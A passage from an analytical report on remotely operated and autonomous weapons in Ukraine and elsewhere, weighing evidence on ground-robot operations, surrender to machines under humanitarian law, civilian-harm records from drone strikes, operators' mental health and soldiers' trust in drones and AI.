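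Most of these studies involved cars on roads, and some left out the failures that matter most in war. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) tested nine licensed drivers in a simulator but excluded any run in which the vehicle rolled over or left the road for five seconds. A military trial would need to count those runs, because a robot that rolls over under fire is probably lost.

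Shooting through the same link is easier if the robot is standing still, but the target may be moving. During a half-second delay, a man running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres, and he may drop his rifle in that time. Tracking software can keep the gun aimed at him but can't establish who he is. Defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that letting ground robots decide whom to kill would be very dangerous, because children and elderly people still live where Ukrainian forces operate.

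### What 22,000 missions were for

Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions at the front in three months. The defence ministry put the first-quarter total at 24,500, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026). The monthly total rose from 2,900 in November 2025 to over 9,000 in March, while the number of units using robots rose from 67 to 167.

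These totals don't show how many missions involved fighting, but the share was probably small. In April the monthly total passed 10,000, and most of those missions delivered supplies, according to the Milwaukee Independent. Kryzhanivska's estimate that robots do 80% of front-line logistics doesn't show what share of robot missions carry supplies.

Zelenskyy also said the robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times, which would be true only if a soldier would otherwise have died on every trip. If a soldier would have died on one trip in 50, a hypothetical rate, the robots saved about 440 lives. That would still be a large benefit from machines that can cost $10,000 to $30,000 each.

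Supply runs can also take up a lot of an operator's time. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a soldier whose unit used one Termit robot for 18 trips in a month, totaling 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours per trip. If someone has to steer throughout, each operator can run only one robot at a time (a fan-out of one).

### Three operations and the evidence for them

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using aerial drones and ground robots, with no infantry in the first wave. Some robots carried machine guns, some laid or cleared mines, and some drove up to dugouts and exploded. The Counteroffensive (2025), which interviewed officers from the unit, describes the attack as a test of whether several units could coordinate dozens of machines, and reports that expectations of success were low.

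People steered the ground robots manually by remote control, according to a CSIS finding cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A Khartiia pilot told Hnidyi of Reuters that crews usually stay at least 2 km away.

Most of the evidence comes from the brigade itself. Its spokesperson announced the attack on 20 December without specifying when it took place, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024). Reuters could not verify the claim. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, which seems to misdate the assault to 2025, reports that the Wall Street Journal watched footage of it. The brigade told the Journal that soldiers went in after the unmanned assault to secure the position and found Russian bodies.

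An armed robot reportedly held a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Its human operator was about 10 km away, according to a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps. The defence still needed people behind the line, although the spokesperson called it "fully robotic". The Cipher Brief mentions reloading every 48 hours, so somebody presumably handled the ammunition and batteries. Business Insider (2025) could not verify where or when the corps had filmed its footage.

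The capture Zelenskyy announced on 13 April 2026 has the weakest support. He said Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only drones and ground robots for the first time in the war, that the Russians there had surrendered, and that Ukraine had no losses. He did not give the exact location or scale. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian analyst and former security service officer, thought it was probably a small, secondary position, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026). The announcement also doesn't establish who controlled the machines, though people probably steered them.

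The claim that this was the first such capture is also doubtful. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade had made the same claim in July 2025, about an operation that also ended in surrender. Zelenskyy may have been describing that operation. 404 Media suggests he meant the Khartiia assault, but the Journal mentioned no surrender in its account of that assault.

### Surrendering to a machine

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Lawyers call such a person *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. The law doesn't prescribe a signal for surrender. According to *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), states widely accept laying down weapons and raising hands as signs of surrender, while a white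 flag traditionally means only a wish to negotiate.

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project reduces the risk of misunderstanding by arranging surrenders in advance. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline and learns where to meet a drone. When it arrives, he faces it and raises his hands, and the operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him. He then follows it to Ukrainian soldiers, who take him prisoner. If he loses sight of the drone, he has to wait for another one.

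Jasutis and colleagues call the project a great success, but their main figure is the number of requests from people asking about surrendering, more than 4,000 by January 2023. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023) found it unclear how many had surrendered, and mentions one case that Ukraine had confirmed with a video.

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade hit Russian fortifications in the Kharkiv region with FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives. When another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians read the message through a drone's camera. Aerial drones led two survivors to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield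 capitulation to robots* adds that infantry entered the position only afterwards.

A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes what seems to be the same event very differently, reporting 17 prisoners and a robot that broadcast the message "Surrender or die". The other accounts rely mainly on the brigade, so they don't establish which number is right.

In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed ground robot. The Lowy Institute places this near Lyman, while the Irish broadcaster RTÉ places it in Zaporizhzhia. Tangermann's *Sir Render* describes a video that appears to show the men leaving a building with their arms raised, one of them covered in blood, while a second drone seems to watch them. Soldiers have surrendered to unmanned vehicles since at least 1991, when Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, signalled their surrender to an American Pioneer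 drone that was assessing damage from a naval bombardment. Ground troops then landed and took them prisoner.

Armies have a reason to publicize successful surrenders, because doing so may encourage more of them. These cases therefore can't show how often operators miss or ignore a signal.

### What the operator can see and must do

A camera can show raised hands but not a grenade under a coat. Jasutis and colleagues imagine 40 soldiers who lay down their weapons and walk towards enemy trenches until 20 of them start to run. Those 20 may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire. It matters whether anyone had told them to walk slowly, and a drone without a loudspeaker can't give that instruction. An FPV pilot may also have only seconds to notice raised hands. If terminal guidance has taken over and the link has failed, the pilot can't call off the attack even if another drone shows the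 surrender.

Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers can surrender to an aircraft, because its crew usually can't take prisoners. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they couldn't surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Adam Roberts, a scholar of international relations, called that advice "dogmatic and wrong".

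William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two US Army majors writing in Articles of War, also reject a blanket rule. They compare the drone operator in Ukraine's programme to a lone infantryman who meets a group of Russians and leads them back to his unit. In their view, Russian soldiers have surrendered once they raise their hands and follow the drone, even if it is unarmed, because soldiers can also surrender to an unarmed medic.

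The US military manual requires that accepting a surrender be feasible. Jasutis and colleagues object that Article 41 contains no such condition, although their own test depends on whether the enemy could reasonably notice the offer and respond. The disagreement matters less for an operator who can plainly see raised hands and hold her fire. Even the manual forbids forces to refuse a surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient. Jasutis and colleagues say that a unit that can't escort its prisoners must release them unharmed, even if they may rejoin the enemy. A robot's inability to restrain prisoners is therefore not a legal reason to shoot someone who surrenders.

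Once a soldier is in Ukrainian hands, the Third Geneva Convention requires his captors to protect, feed and clothe him and give him medical care. If he is in their hands as soon as he starts following the drone, these duties begin while the nearest Ukrainian may still be kilometres away. The operator's unit has to make sure no other Ukrainian crew attacks him on the way. If he is too badly wounded to walk, somebody may have to fetch him.

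### Safer soldiers and fewer people on the spot

Distance can make it easier to spare an enemy. Taking prisoners is dangerous, and fake surrenders make soldiers less willing to do it. Jasutis and colleagues cite Sri Lanka's army chief, who said in 2001 that Tamil Tiger fighters often hid suicide bombers among those surrendering, and few of his soldiers would risk taking a prisoner. In Iraq in 2003, American troops became much quicker to shoot after ambushes by men who had pretended to surrender. A robot operator can wait for a clearer signal because she would lose only the machine in an ambush. The law may require her only to accept a clear surrender. Reeves and Thurnher, two American military lawyers, reject the ICRC's view that attackers owe the enemy more than that.

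Some danger remains, however, because somebody still has to search the prisoners when they reach friendly lines. People on the spot can also discover things that a camera misses. In Uruzgan, staff at Kandahar wanted helicopters to stop and search the convoy, which would probably have shown that its passengers were civilians. The Lowy Institute describes footage from January 2026 in which a robot drove anti-tank mines into a building. An attack like this gives nobody a chance to check the rooms first.

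The benefit is clearer for a force's own wounded. The Cipher Brief reports that evacuation in Ukraine now takes 24 to 72 hours, and that one soldier lost a leg because a fairly simple shrapnel wound was treated too late. TechRadar reports that a robot carried two soldiers nearly 8 km to safety after an FPV drone wounded them. A robot can make such a trip without exposing a driver or a medic, but without a medic, nobody can stop renewed bleeding on the way. Somebody also has to lift a soldier who can't climb aboard.

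Enemy wounded are worse off when a robot replaces infantry. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian ground robot survives artillery strike and helps repel Russian assault* (2026) relays the manufacturer's account of an armed robot that killed one Russian soldier and wounded another. Infantry in that position might have been able to reach and treat the wounded man, though they might also have been too exhausted or frightened to try, or have died in the shelling that followed.

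The alternative to a robot is often fewer soldiers than a full infantry squad. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 km of front. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and eventually by 80%. The remaining infantry would still have to search prisoners and collect the wounded along the same length of front.

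## Records of civilian harm from drones

Supporters of remotely piloted aircraft argue that distance protects civilians as well as crews, because crews in no danger can take their time and fire one accurate missile. In a 2013 speech quoted in Truthdig's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*, President Obama called conventional air power "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties.

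### The case for watching and waiting

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School and a former Air Force officer, gave the best-known moral argument for drones. He holds that a commander who sends someone to achieve a worthwhile goal must not expose that person to deadly risks that don't help achieve it. On this view, a commander shouldn't send a soldier to defuse a bomb if a robot can do it, or a pilot over enemy guns if a drone can go instead. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones are part of "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

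His principle is about protecting the attacker's own people, and it applies only if other things are equal. If drones killed more civilians than crewed aircraft did, there could be no duty to use them. The argument therefore also depends on how drones affect civilians, and the best factual claim in their favor is that drone crews can have more time to decide. A jet pilot who is short of fuel may have only minutes, while a Reaper crew can follow a car for hours, wait until it has left a crowded market, and hand over to a fresh crew.

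But the crews in Uruzgan and Kabul also had hours to watch, and they still mistook civilians for fighters.

### Ten times likelier per engagement

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research group with close ties to the US military, used classified data to compare air strikes by drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The crewed aircraft were fighter jets, according to The Guardian's *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (2013). Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes his two main results, that drone strikes caused about as many civilian casualties "per incident" as strikes by crewed aircraft, but were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties "per engagement".

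An engagement is presumably any attack, and an incident an attack that harmed civilians. Suppose jets make 1,000 attacks and drones make 100, and each harm civilians in ten attacks, with three casualties per incident. Both cause 30 casualties, but a drone attack is ten times as likely to harm civilians. Truthdig's statement that drone strikes cause ten times as many casualties as attacks by crewed aircraft is fair per attack, but could be badly wrong about the totals.

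Lewis published the finding in the journal PRISM with Sarah Holewinski, who directed the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. Holewinski attributed the gap to jet pilots' training, which had included clear instructions and practice in protecting civilians. The timing fits this explanation. Geographical Imaginations (2013) points out that the period followed General McChrystal's measures to reduce civilian casualties from air operations, and that the number of drone strikes was rising dramatically. If training explains the gap, an air force could close it without changing the aircraft.

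Drones may also have flown missions that were more dangerous to civilians. For missions alone to explain a tenfold gap, some would have to be at least ten times as dangerous to civilians as others, and the dangerous ones would have to make up a much larger share of drone missions than of jet missions. For example, suppose attacks in villages harm civilians 10% of the time and attacks on empty roads 0.5% of the time. Drones would have to make about 90% of their attacks in villages, and jets only about 5%, to produce a gap of roughly that size. This is possible, but differences in missions probably explain only part of the gap.

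A third possible cause is that drone strikes are recorded more completely. A drone that stays overhead may film casualties that a jet's crew leaves too soon to see, which would make drones look worse than they are.

Outsiders can't choose between these explanations because the study is secret except for its executive summary, as Just Security notes. Lewis later wrote that the aircraft's characteristics alone don't settle the question. His result covers one year of one war. If accurate, it shows that drones are not automatically safer for civilians, but not that they are inherently more dangerous.

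### Short-range drones in Ukraine

The American crews in Lewis's comparison worked under rules meant to limit civilian harm. In Ukraine, UN investigators have documented operators who attacked civilians on purpose.

UN monitors count "short-range drones" separately from missiles and long-range drones. The category includes FPV drones and small reusable aircraft that drop explosives. According to Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), these drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that they killed 111 and injured 710 in July 2026 alone, the highest monthly toll of the war.

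*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, gives the latest verified figures, 68 civilians killed and 380 injured in October. The table also includes UN figures reported by Gwara Media (2026) for February and by EconoTimes in *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Casualties from short-range drones | All civilian casualties | Drones' share |
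|---|---|---|---|
| February | 274 | 945 | 29% |
| July | 821 | 3,047 | 27% |
| September | 562 | 2,433 | 23% |
| October | 448 | 2,353 | 19% |

These drones harmed far more people in October than in February. Their share of casualties fell only because casualties from other weapons grew even faster.

### The attacks around Kherson

Russian forces withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 and now hold the opposite bank of the Dnipro River. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, examines drone attacks from that bank since July 2024. The investigators, appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, interviewed 91 people and examined more than 300 published videos. They established where 124 had been filmed and interviewed some of the people in them.

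In the cases the Commission investigated, the targets were visibly civilian, and it identified no soldiers or military equipment at the scene. Most attacks took place in daylight. The operator watched live video, chose a target and released an explosive. One drone followed a 23-year-old woman cycling into Kherson and injured her leg. Others hit buses, taxis and ambulances. Some operators used the time and clear view that are supposed to protect civilians to harm them more effectively. In some attacks on cars, they waited until the car had stopped and the passengers were opening the doors, which probably made the explosion deadlier.

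The Commission concluded that the attacks were war crimes and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended its findings to a 300 km stretch of the river and added a finding of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes. Local authorities there had counted more than 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024.

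Russia says it attacks only military targets, and it doesn't recognise the Commission. The attacks have continued. In August 2026, President Zelenskyy posted a video that he said showed a Russian drone chasing a vegetable seller in Kherson and hitting the car where the man tried to hide. The man survived and described his injuries to the regional administration, according to Business Day's *Russia and Ukraine trade drone attacks with 5 killed in each country* (2026).

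The videos show that many attacks were deliberate, although they can't show what proportion of Russian operators attack civilians, because the channels chose what to publish. A person selected each target and could have held fire, so human control doesn't by itself make an attack lawful. Requiring approval protects civilians only if the person who approves is trying to spare them. Replacing these operators with software wouldn't necessarily help, since the same commanders would decide what the software should attack.

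### Orders and published videos

Posts on Russian Telegram channels linked to the drone units called part of the Kherson area a "red zone". A standard message read: "Any transport in the red zone is a legitimate target." An operator who follows that rule has no reason to check who is in a car. The law of war doesn't allow this, because civilians who ignore a warning to leave are still civilians.

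The Commission inferred an organisational policy from the pattern of attacks. Different units used the same methods for months over a wide area, which required drones, crews and money, and the Commission knew of no attempt by the Russian authorities to stop the attacks. It traced the units to the "Dnepr" Group of Forces under Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. In July 2025, Teplinsky briefed Russia's defence minister on a system for operating drones under a single plan and tracking their use. If it worked as he described, commanders could have learned what their crews were doing.

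One channel had more than 50,000 followers and published videos and threats almost every day. Many of the videos resembled video games, with music and mocking captions. They gave operators an audience for attacks on civilians, and the Commission treats them as a sign that somebody was encouraging the attacks. It also found that publishing videos of civilians being killed and injured was itself the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026), in *UN*, report that such videos were still appearing in September 2026.

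A local ceasefire near Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, gives some indication of how much civilian harm depends on decisions made above the operator. While it lasted, the UN mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region, only casualties from mines. Weapons of all types killed or injured 111 civilians in the region in October, compared with 458 in Kherson city alone in July. The mission says only that the ceasefire may partly explain the fall.

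### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine rewards its drone units through a scheme called the Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. Units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and for each weapon or vehicle they destroy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They can spend the points on equipment in a government online shop, Brave1 Market. At least two videos must support each claim.

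The point values have changed with the government's priorities. An illustration accompanying Khomenko's *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators* (April 2025) shows "+40 points" over a burning tank. By that August, a tank was worth eight points and a Russian drone pilot 25 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The government later added points for reconnaissance and for missions with ground robots. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since extended the scheme to snipers and some air-defence missions, and introduced a multiplier to encourage the use of new technology.

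Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that 95% of drone units have joined the scheme.

The scheme's defenders argue that it gives scarce equipment to the units that use it best. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme, says, "The more you destroy, the more you receive." UNITED24 Media adds that successful units no longer have to raise money from the public. The video requirement also gives the army a record of many attacks that might otherwise go unrecorded.

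Critics worry that the points turn killing into a game. A more practical concern is that they encourage units to look for targets they are more likely to misidentify. A drone pilot is worth three times as much as a tank, which makes military sense. But while a tank is easy to recognise, a pilot may be working in a house or beside an ordinary car, where it is harder to tell her from a civilian.

The scheme also rewards results that a camera can confirm. An operator who looks carefully at a man, decides that he is a farmer and flies on has made a good decision but has no hit to submit. If reviewers check the videos only for an explosion, a unit could earn points for hitting a wrongly identified person. The videos could instead discourage wrongful attacks if reviewers also check who was hit and the army punishes such attacks. Records of which claims were rejected, and why, would help to show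 which effect the videos have.

### What the counts leave out

The UN totals for short-range drones don't include the number of attacks, so they can't be used to calculate a rate like Lewis's. But the Kherson region's governor reported about 3,300 Russian drone attacks over 30 days in the summer of 2024, with seven people killed and 112 injured. That is 3.6 casualties per 100 attacks. Drones that missed or attacked soldiers would also count as attacks, so the low rate doesn't show that operators were careful.

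The totals also don't separate drones by who or what steered them. The Zaporizhzhia petrol-station strike, in which software may have chosen the aim point, is counted the same way as an attack flown entirely by hand. Drones dropped mines around Kherson, and someone who later steps on one may be counted as a mine casualty rather than a drone casualty.

Counts can also differ because researchers disagree about who was a civilian. Just Security reports that Lewis criticised organisations such as the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, for leaving out people of "unknown" status. If strikes kill 60 known fighters, 10 known civilians and 30 people of unknown status, civilians could make up between 10% and 40% of the dead.

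The largest gap in the records is for territory under Russian control. For October 2026, the UN mission verified that weapons of all kinds killed 12 civilians and injured 18 in occupied Ukraine. Russian authorities claimed at least 90 killed and 306 injured there, and another 59 killed and 402 injured in Russia. The mission couldn't verify most of these claims because it lacks access and independent sources.

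UN figures suggest that the mission misses many of the injured in occupied territory. Across the July figures in Frontliner, the September figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026) and the October figures, the mission verified 55 deaths and 112 injuries there, so a third of the recorded casualties died. Elsewhere in Ukraine, the proportion was about 14%. Differences in weapons or medical care could explain some of this difference, but deaths are also harder to overlook than injuries. If the true proportion in occupied territory were also 14%, the 55 deaths would imply about 335 injuries, three times the number recorded.

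The Commission had the same difficulty with Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians. It interviewed people who had left the occupied areas, but none had witnessed such an attack, and Russia didn't answer its questions. It therefore reached no conclusion.

Even a clear video of a strike may not show what the operator intended. In August 2026, a drone hit a crowded beach in the Russian resort of Arkhipo-Osipovka, killing seven people, four of them children, according to regional authorities. Business Day describes footage of the impact with what sounded like gunfire in the background. The crew may have aimed at the beach, or the gunfire may have knocked the drone off course. The drone's planned route or its operator's video could help show which happened, but Ukraine had not commented.

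## Surveys and health studies of operators and soldiers

Researchers have to ask operators what they felt before or after a strike, or consult their medical records, because video doesn't show it. Their work considers two opposing hypotheses. The first is that distance makes killing easier, because the operator is safe, the target is a small figure on a screen, and the work may come to feel like a video game. The second is that long, close viewing makes killing harder to bear, because the operator may watch a man for days before the strike and then see his body.

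Jean Otto, an epidemiologist who studied drone pilots' medical records, expected to find more mental illness among them than among other pilots. In *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, Kelly quotes her as saying that drone pilots "witness the carnage", while pilots of crewed aircraft "get out of there as soon as possible".

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s tested in a laboratory how distance affects people's willingness to hurt someone. Participants gave a man fake electric shocks that they thought were real. When he was in another room, 65% went up to the highest shock, but only 30% did when they had to hold his hand against a metal plate. But participants could neither see nor touch the man in the other room, whereas a Reaper crew can see a target's children from thousands of kilometres away.

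Both hypotheses may be true, since an operator could find it easy to fire and still have nightmares about it for years afterward.

### Medical records and questionnaires

Otto and her colleague Bryant Webber published their study in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013). They compared all 709 drone pilots who served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011 with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft (Psychiatric News, 2013). They counted 12 outcomes, including diagnosed disorders and counselling for problems such as relationship trouble. According to TIME, drone pilots had 60% more of these outcomes, but the difference was no longer significant once Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental-health problems.

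*Eye in the Sky*, a review in a military health journal, reports that 8.2% of drone pilots and 6% of the other pilots had at least one of these outcomes, a relative difference of only 37%. The difference in yearly rates is larger, probably because the drone pilots had fewer years of records, which raises their yearly rate.

The study is much weaker on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), because only three drone pilots had the diagnosis. People with PTSD relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge for more than a month. *Eye in the Sky* gives rates of 0.9 per 1,000 persons for drone pilots and 0.7 for the other pilots, but three cases among 709 pilots is 4.2 per 1,000, so these must be rates per 1,000 years of service. The 95% confidence interval for drone pilots runs from 0.3 to 2.7, so their true rate could have been less than half the other pilots' estimated rate,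 or nearly four times as high.

In Air Force medical records up to June 2019, after adjustment, the 2,687 drone pilots had a rate of mental and behavioural problems 56% below that of other Air Force occupations, and the rate for crewed-aircraft pilots who had deployed was 69% below. Drone sensor operators and intelligence coordinators did not have a lower rate than other occupations, and their PTSD rate was 32% higher. These crew members watch much the same video as the pilots, so part of the difference may come from stricter medical screening of pilots or from pilots' reluctance to report symptoms.

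More cases of post-traumatic stress appear in anonymous questionnaires than in medical records. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 American Predator and Reaper crew members about 17 symptoms in the past month. Forty-seven people (4.3%) met the criteria, which required at least one symptom of reliving an event, three of avoidance and two of being on edge, all moderate or worse.

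*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) gives a rate of 1.57%, apparently from the same 2012 survey. This rate includes only people who scored a total of at least 50 out of 85, a stricter test that 17 of the 47 met.

| Group | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US drone crews, 2012 | Pattern of PTSD symptoms | 4.3% |
| US drone crews, 2012 | PTSD score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
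| US drone crews, 2010 | PTSD score of 50 or more | 5% |
| Airmen in non-combat jobs at the same base, 2010 | High risk of PTSD | 2% |
| US soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan | High level of PTSD symptoms | 12–17% |
| US drone crews, 2012 | High general distress | 10.7% |
| US drone crews, 2010 | High general distress | About 20% |
| 296 US drone operators, survey published in 2011 | High exhaustion | 14–26% |

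High exhaustion, defined as feeling burned out, drained or used up on at least one day a week, was several times as common as PTSD symptoms.

Distress roughly halved between 2010 and 2012. During that time, the Air Force had placed psychologists with security clearances inside drone units, which may have helped. But the mix of respondents also changed. Crew members with more than two years in their post, who were more likely to have PTSD symptoms, fell from 64% of respondents in 2010 to 42% in 2012.

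*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), a later study of 715 crew members, found a PTSD rate of 6.15%, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). Everyone in the study had witnessed at least one traumatic event, and the researchers used a newer definition of PTSD, so the result doesn't establish an increase since 2012.

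These rates conflict with the review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, which describes PTSD rates among drone operators as comparable to or higher than those of some combat troops. The review cites a rate of 8.2% among US Army operators. Otto and Webber give the same figure for all mental-health outcomes combined, so the number needs checking against the original study.

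### Combat exposure and the working week

When Chappelle's team surveyed crews in 2012, they mainly attributed their stress to too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. In 2010 crews had also named the difficulty of combining war with family life, and badly designed workstations. These answers are good evidence about working conditions but weaker evidence about what makes people ill, because it is easier to complain about a work schedule than to admit to still being distressed by a strike.

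Working conditions also seem to be linked to PTSD, though less clearly than the main figures suggest. In Chappelle and colleagues' final model, people with at least 25 months in their post were 2.6 times as likely to meet the PTSD criteria as those with less time, and people who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely as those who worked 30 to 50. But in a model that included all the recorded factors, the ratios fell to about 1.8 and 1.7, and neither differed clearly from 1.

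Time in post can't show whether symptoms come from seeing strikes or from working nights, because someone with three years in a crew has done more of both. The researchers didn't ask which traumatic events respondents had witnessed. A quarter of respondents had deployed to combat before joining a drone crew, and some of their symptoms may date from then.

The 2019 study did include questions about events. People were more likely to meet the PTSD criteria if they had witnessed more events in which bystanders died, or felt they shared responsibility for such a death. Working 51 hours or more a week also raised the odds.

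Sleep problems make the two causes especially hard to separate. Among people who didn't meet the PTSD criteria in 2012, 32% reported trouble sleeping. This counts as one of the two "on edge" symptoms the criteria require, so an operator whose night shifts disrupt their sleep can meet part of the criteria without any trauma.

The daily return home is the least tested explanation. *Eye in the Sky* describes American crews who drive home to their families an hour after a combat sortie over the Middle East. None of these studies compared such crews with others who fly the same missions but live together on a base, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of going home.

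### Moral injury and moral disengagement

Moral injury is lasting harm that can follow when people commit, witness or fail to prevent acts that violate their moral beliefs. *Profiles of mental health indicators among Ukrainian people recently bereaved* distinguishes between moral injury over one's own conduct and over other people's, and notes a strong link between moral injury and PTSD symptoms. Moral injury doesn't require fear for one's own life, so a remote operator in Nevada can suffer it.

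The finding about bystanders fits this idea, as does a study of more than 2,700 US Army personnel cited by Chappelle and colleagues. In that study, soldiers who saw themselves as responsible for killing had more PTSD symptoms. In both cases it is unclear which causes which, because people who are already unwell may blame themselves more.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid guilt over harm they do. They may use bland words for killing, treat the victims as less than human, or tell themselves that somebody else is responsible. The mocking captions on Russian videos of attacks around Kherson are a clear example of treating victims as less than human. Large crews and software could encourage people to shift responsibility, because each person can blame someone else or the machine.

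But a weaker sense of responsibility does not necessarily change behaviour, at least in a laboratory where no lives are at stake. The cadets in Salatino's study felt less responsible when the software advised them, yet they attacked no more often than without its advice.

Crews' experiences give some support to both hypotheses. Some operators become attached to people they track, and feel grief or remorse when a mission kills bystanders, according to earlier research that Chappelle and colleagues cite. But the Uruzgan crew watched a convoy for hours and grew more suspicious of its passengers. Interviews and transcripts can't show how common each reaction is, because the people who agree to talk, or whose conversations become public, aren't a random sample.

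### Operators within reach of the enemy

Studies of American crews are a poor guide to FPV pilots, who may watch a target for seconds instead of hours but see him at very close range. FPV pilots also work where the enemy can kill them. A pilot near the front may fear for her life, lose friends and then kill someone on the same day, and she doesn't go home after her shift.

Danger might make killing easier for a pilot to justify, since the target may belong to a force that is hunting her. It also adds the ordinary causes of combat trauma to any effects of working through a screen. For pilots in danger, the Air Force's 4.3% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

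There seems to be no comparable survey of FPV pilots to test this. *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical‐Rehabilitation Sample* reports that 67.4% of the active-duty Ukrainian soldiers it studied, all with combat experience, met the requirements for PTSD or its more severe form, complex PTSD. Clinicians made the assessments, which is a strength. But the soldiers were all in medical rehabilitation, so the figure can't be generalized to the whole army, let alone to its drone pilots.

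Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, studied 41 Israeli drone operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that suggest a disorder. These averages don't rule out that a few operators were very unwell, and the sample was too small to find many such cases. At the American rate of 4.3%, about two of the 41 would meet the PTSD criteria.

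### Which aircraft soldiers want overhead

Other surveys ask soldiers whether they trust the machines. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked American ground controllers and observers, who call in air strikes to support troops, whether they would prefer a crewed or an unmanned aircraft in different scenarios. In some scenarios 63% preferred a crewed one, a figure that critics of the study quote in War on the Rocks. Brookings' *Trust but verify* notes that preferences varied with risk, and that respondents leaned towards crewed aircraft when troops were under fire.

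Schneider and Macdonald concluded that respondents wanted pilots with "skin in the game". That is one possible reason for a controller to prefer a jet, and another is what the jet can do. Even CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), which rejects the study's policy conclusions, accepts that the study highlights important limitations of the drones of the time.

Preference also differs from trust. According to War on the Rocks, Schneider and Macdonald define trust as willingness to use an unmanned aircraft for a mission, and confidence as the belief that it can do the job. A controller could prefer a jet but still be willing to call a Reaper if it were the only aircraft nearby.

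CNAS expects troops to learn to trust drones. The critics say that in their experience, controllers who worked with drone pilots came to trust them. Schneider and Macdonald found little support for this in their data. They report in War on the Rocks that controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly in their preference from those who hadn't. But they didn't follow the same controllers over time, so they couldn't see whether anyone's trust grew.

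### What officers say about trusting AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in October 2023 with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, whose features varied at random, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

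Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of a feature is the average difference in trust when that feature changes and the others vary at random:

effect of full autonomy = average trust with full autonomy − average trust with shared control = 0.59 − 0.68 = −0.09

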